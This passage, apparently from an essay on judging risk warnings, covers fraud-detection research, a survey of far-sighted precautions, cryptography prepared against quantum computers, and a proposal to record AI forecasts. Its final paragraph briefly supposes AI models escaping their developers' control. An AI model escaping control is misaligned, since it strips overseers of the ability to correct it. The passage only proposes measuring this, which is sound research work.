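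The study can't show how often employees who allege fraud are right. Dyck and colleagues removed lawsuits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for small sums, so most false accusations never entered the sample. Frauds that nobody discovered are missing too.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, new auditors, investors and the press scrutinized its former clients intensely. If fraud was equally common at other companies, the difference between the two groups in how much fraud came to light shows how much normally stays hidden. Somebody inside a company usually knows about a fraud, so staff must often keep quiet about real wrongdoing.

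### Preparing a decade early

People who warn about superintelligence want others to act before the danger exists. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether people had done this successfully before. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for efforts to deal with a new kind of problem at least ten years in advance. The group briefly investigated 20 leads and thought six were worth pursuing, including work on antibiotic resistance, the spread of nuclear weapons and encryption that quantum computers could not break.

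None of the cases surveyed was clearly as far-sighted as Leo Szilard's efforts in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. In most, the danger was closer or people could test their solutions as they went along. Precedents for solving a problem like AI risk far in advance and without feedback therefore seem rare. But the survey was short, and it may have missed some precedents because successful early action leaves little trace.

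Encryption shows how hard such precautions are to judge. Cryptographers prepared new standards because they feared quantum computers. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the existing cryptography that protects the internet. The newer American standards were unaffected, so a precaution taken against quantum computers may prove its worth against AI.

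### A fairer count

To compare insiders with outsiders, researchers would have to start with warnings rather than disasters. Risk researchers have shown that this kind of sampling is possible. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) mentions a study in which Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared how Europe and the United States regulated 100 risks. They drew the risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000, so nobody could pick the ones that suited an argument.

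Researchers could start recording every public warning and reassurance about AI from company staff, academics and philosophers now, along with any prediction that events could prove wrong within a few years. Unlike a collection of famous cases, this record would include mistakes that people would otherwise forget. Researchers should also ask a random sample of each group for forecasts, because people who speak in public are not typical of their group. After five years, they would know which group had better predicted what models can do and how often they escape their developers' control.
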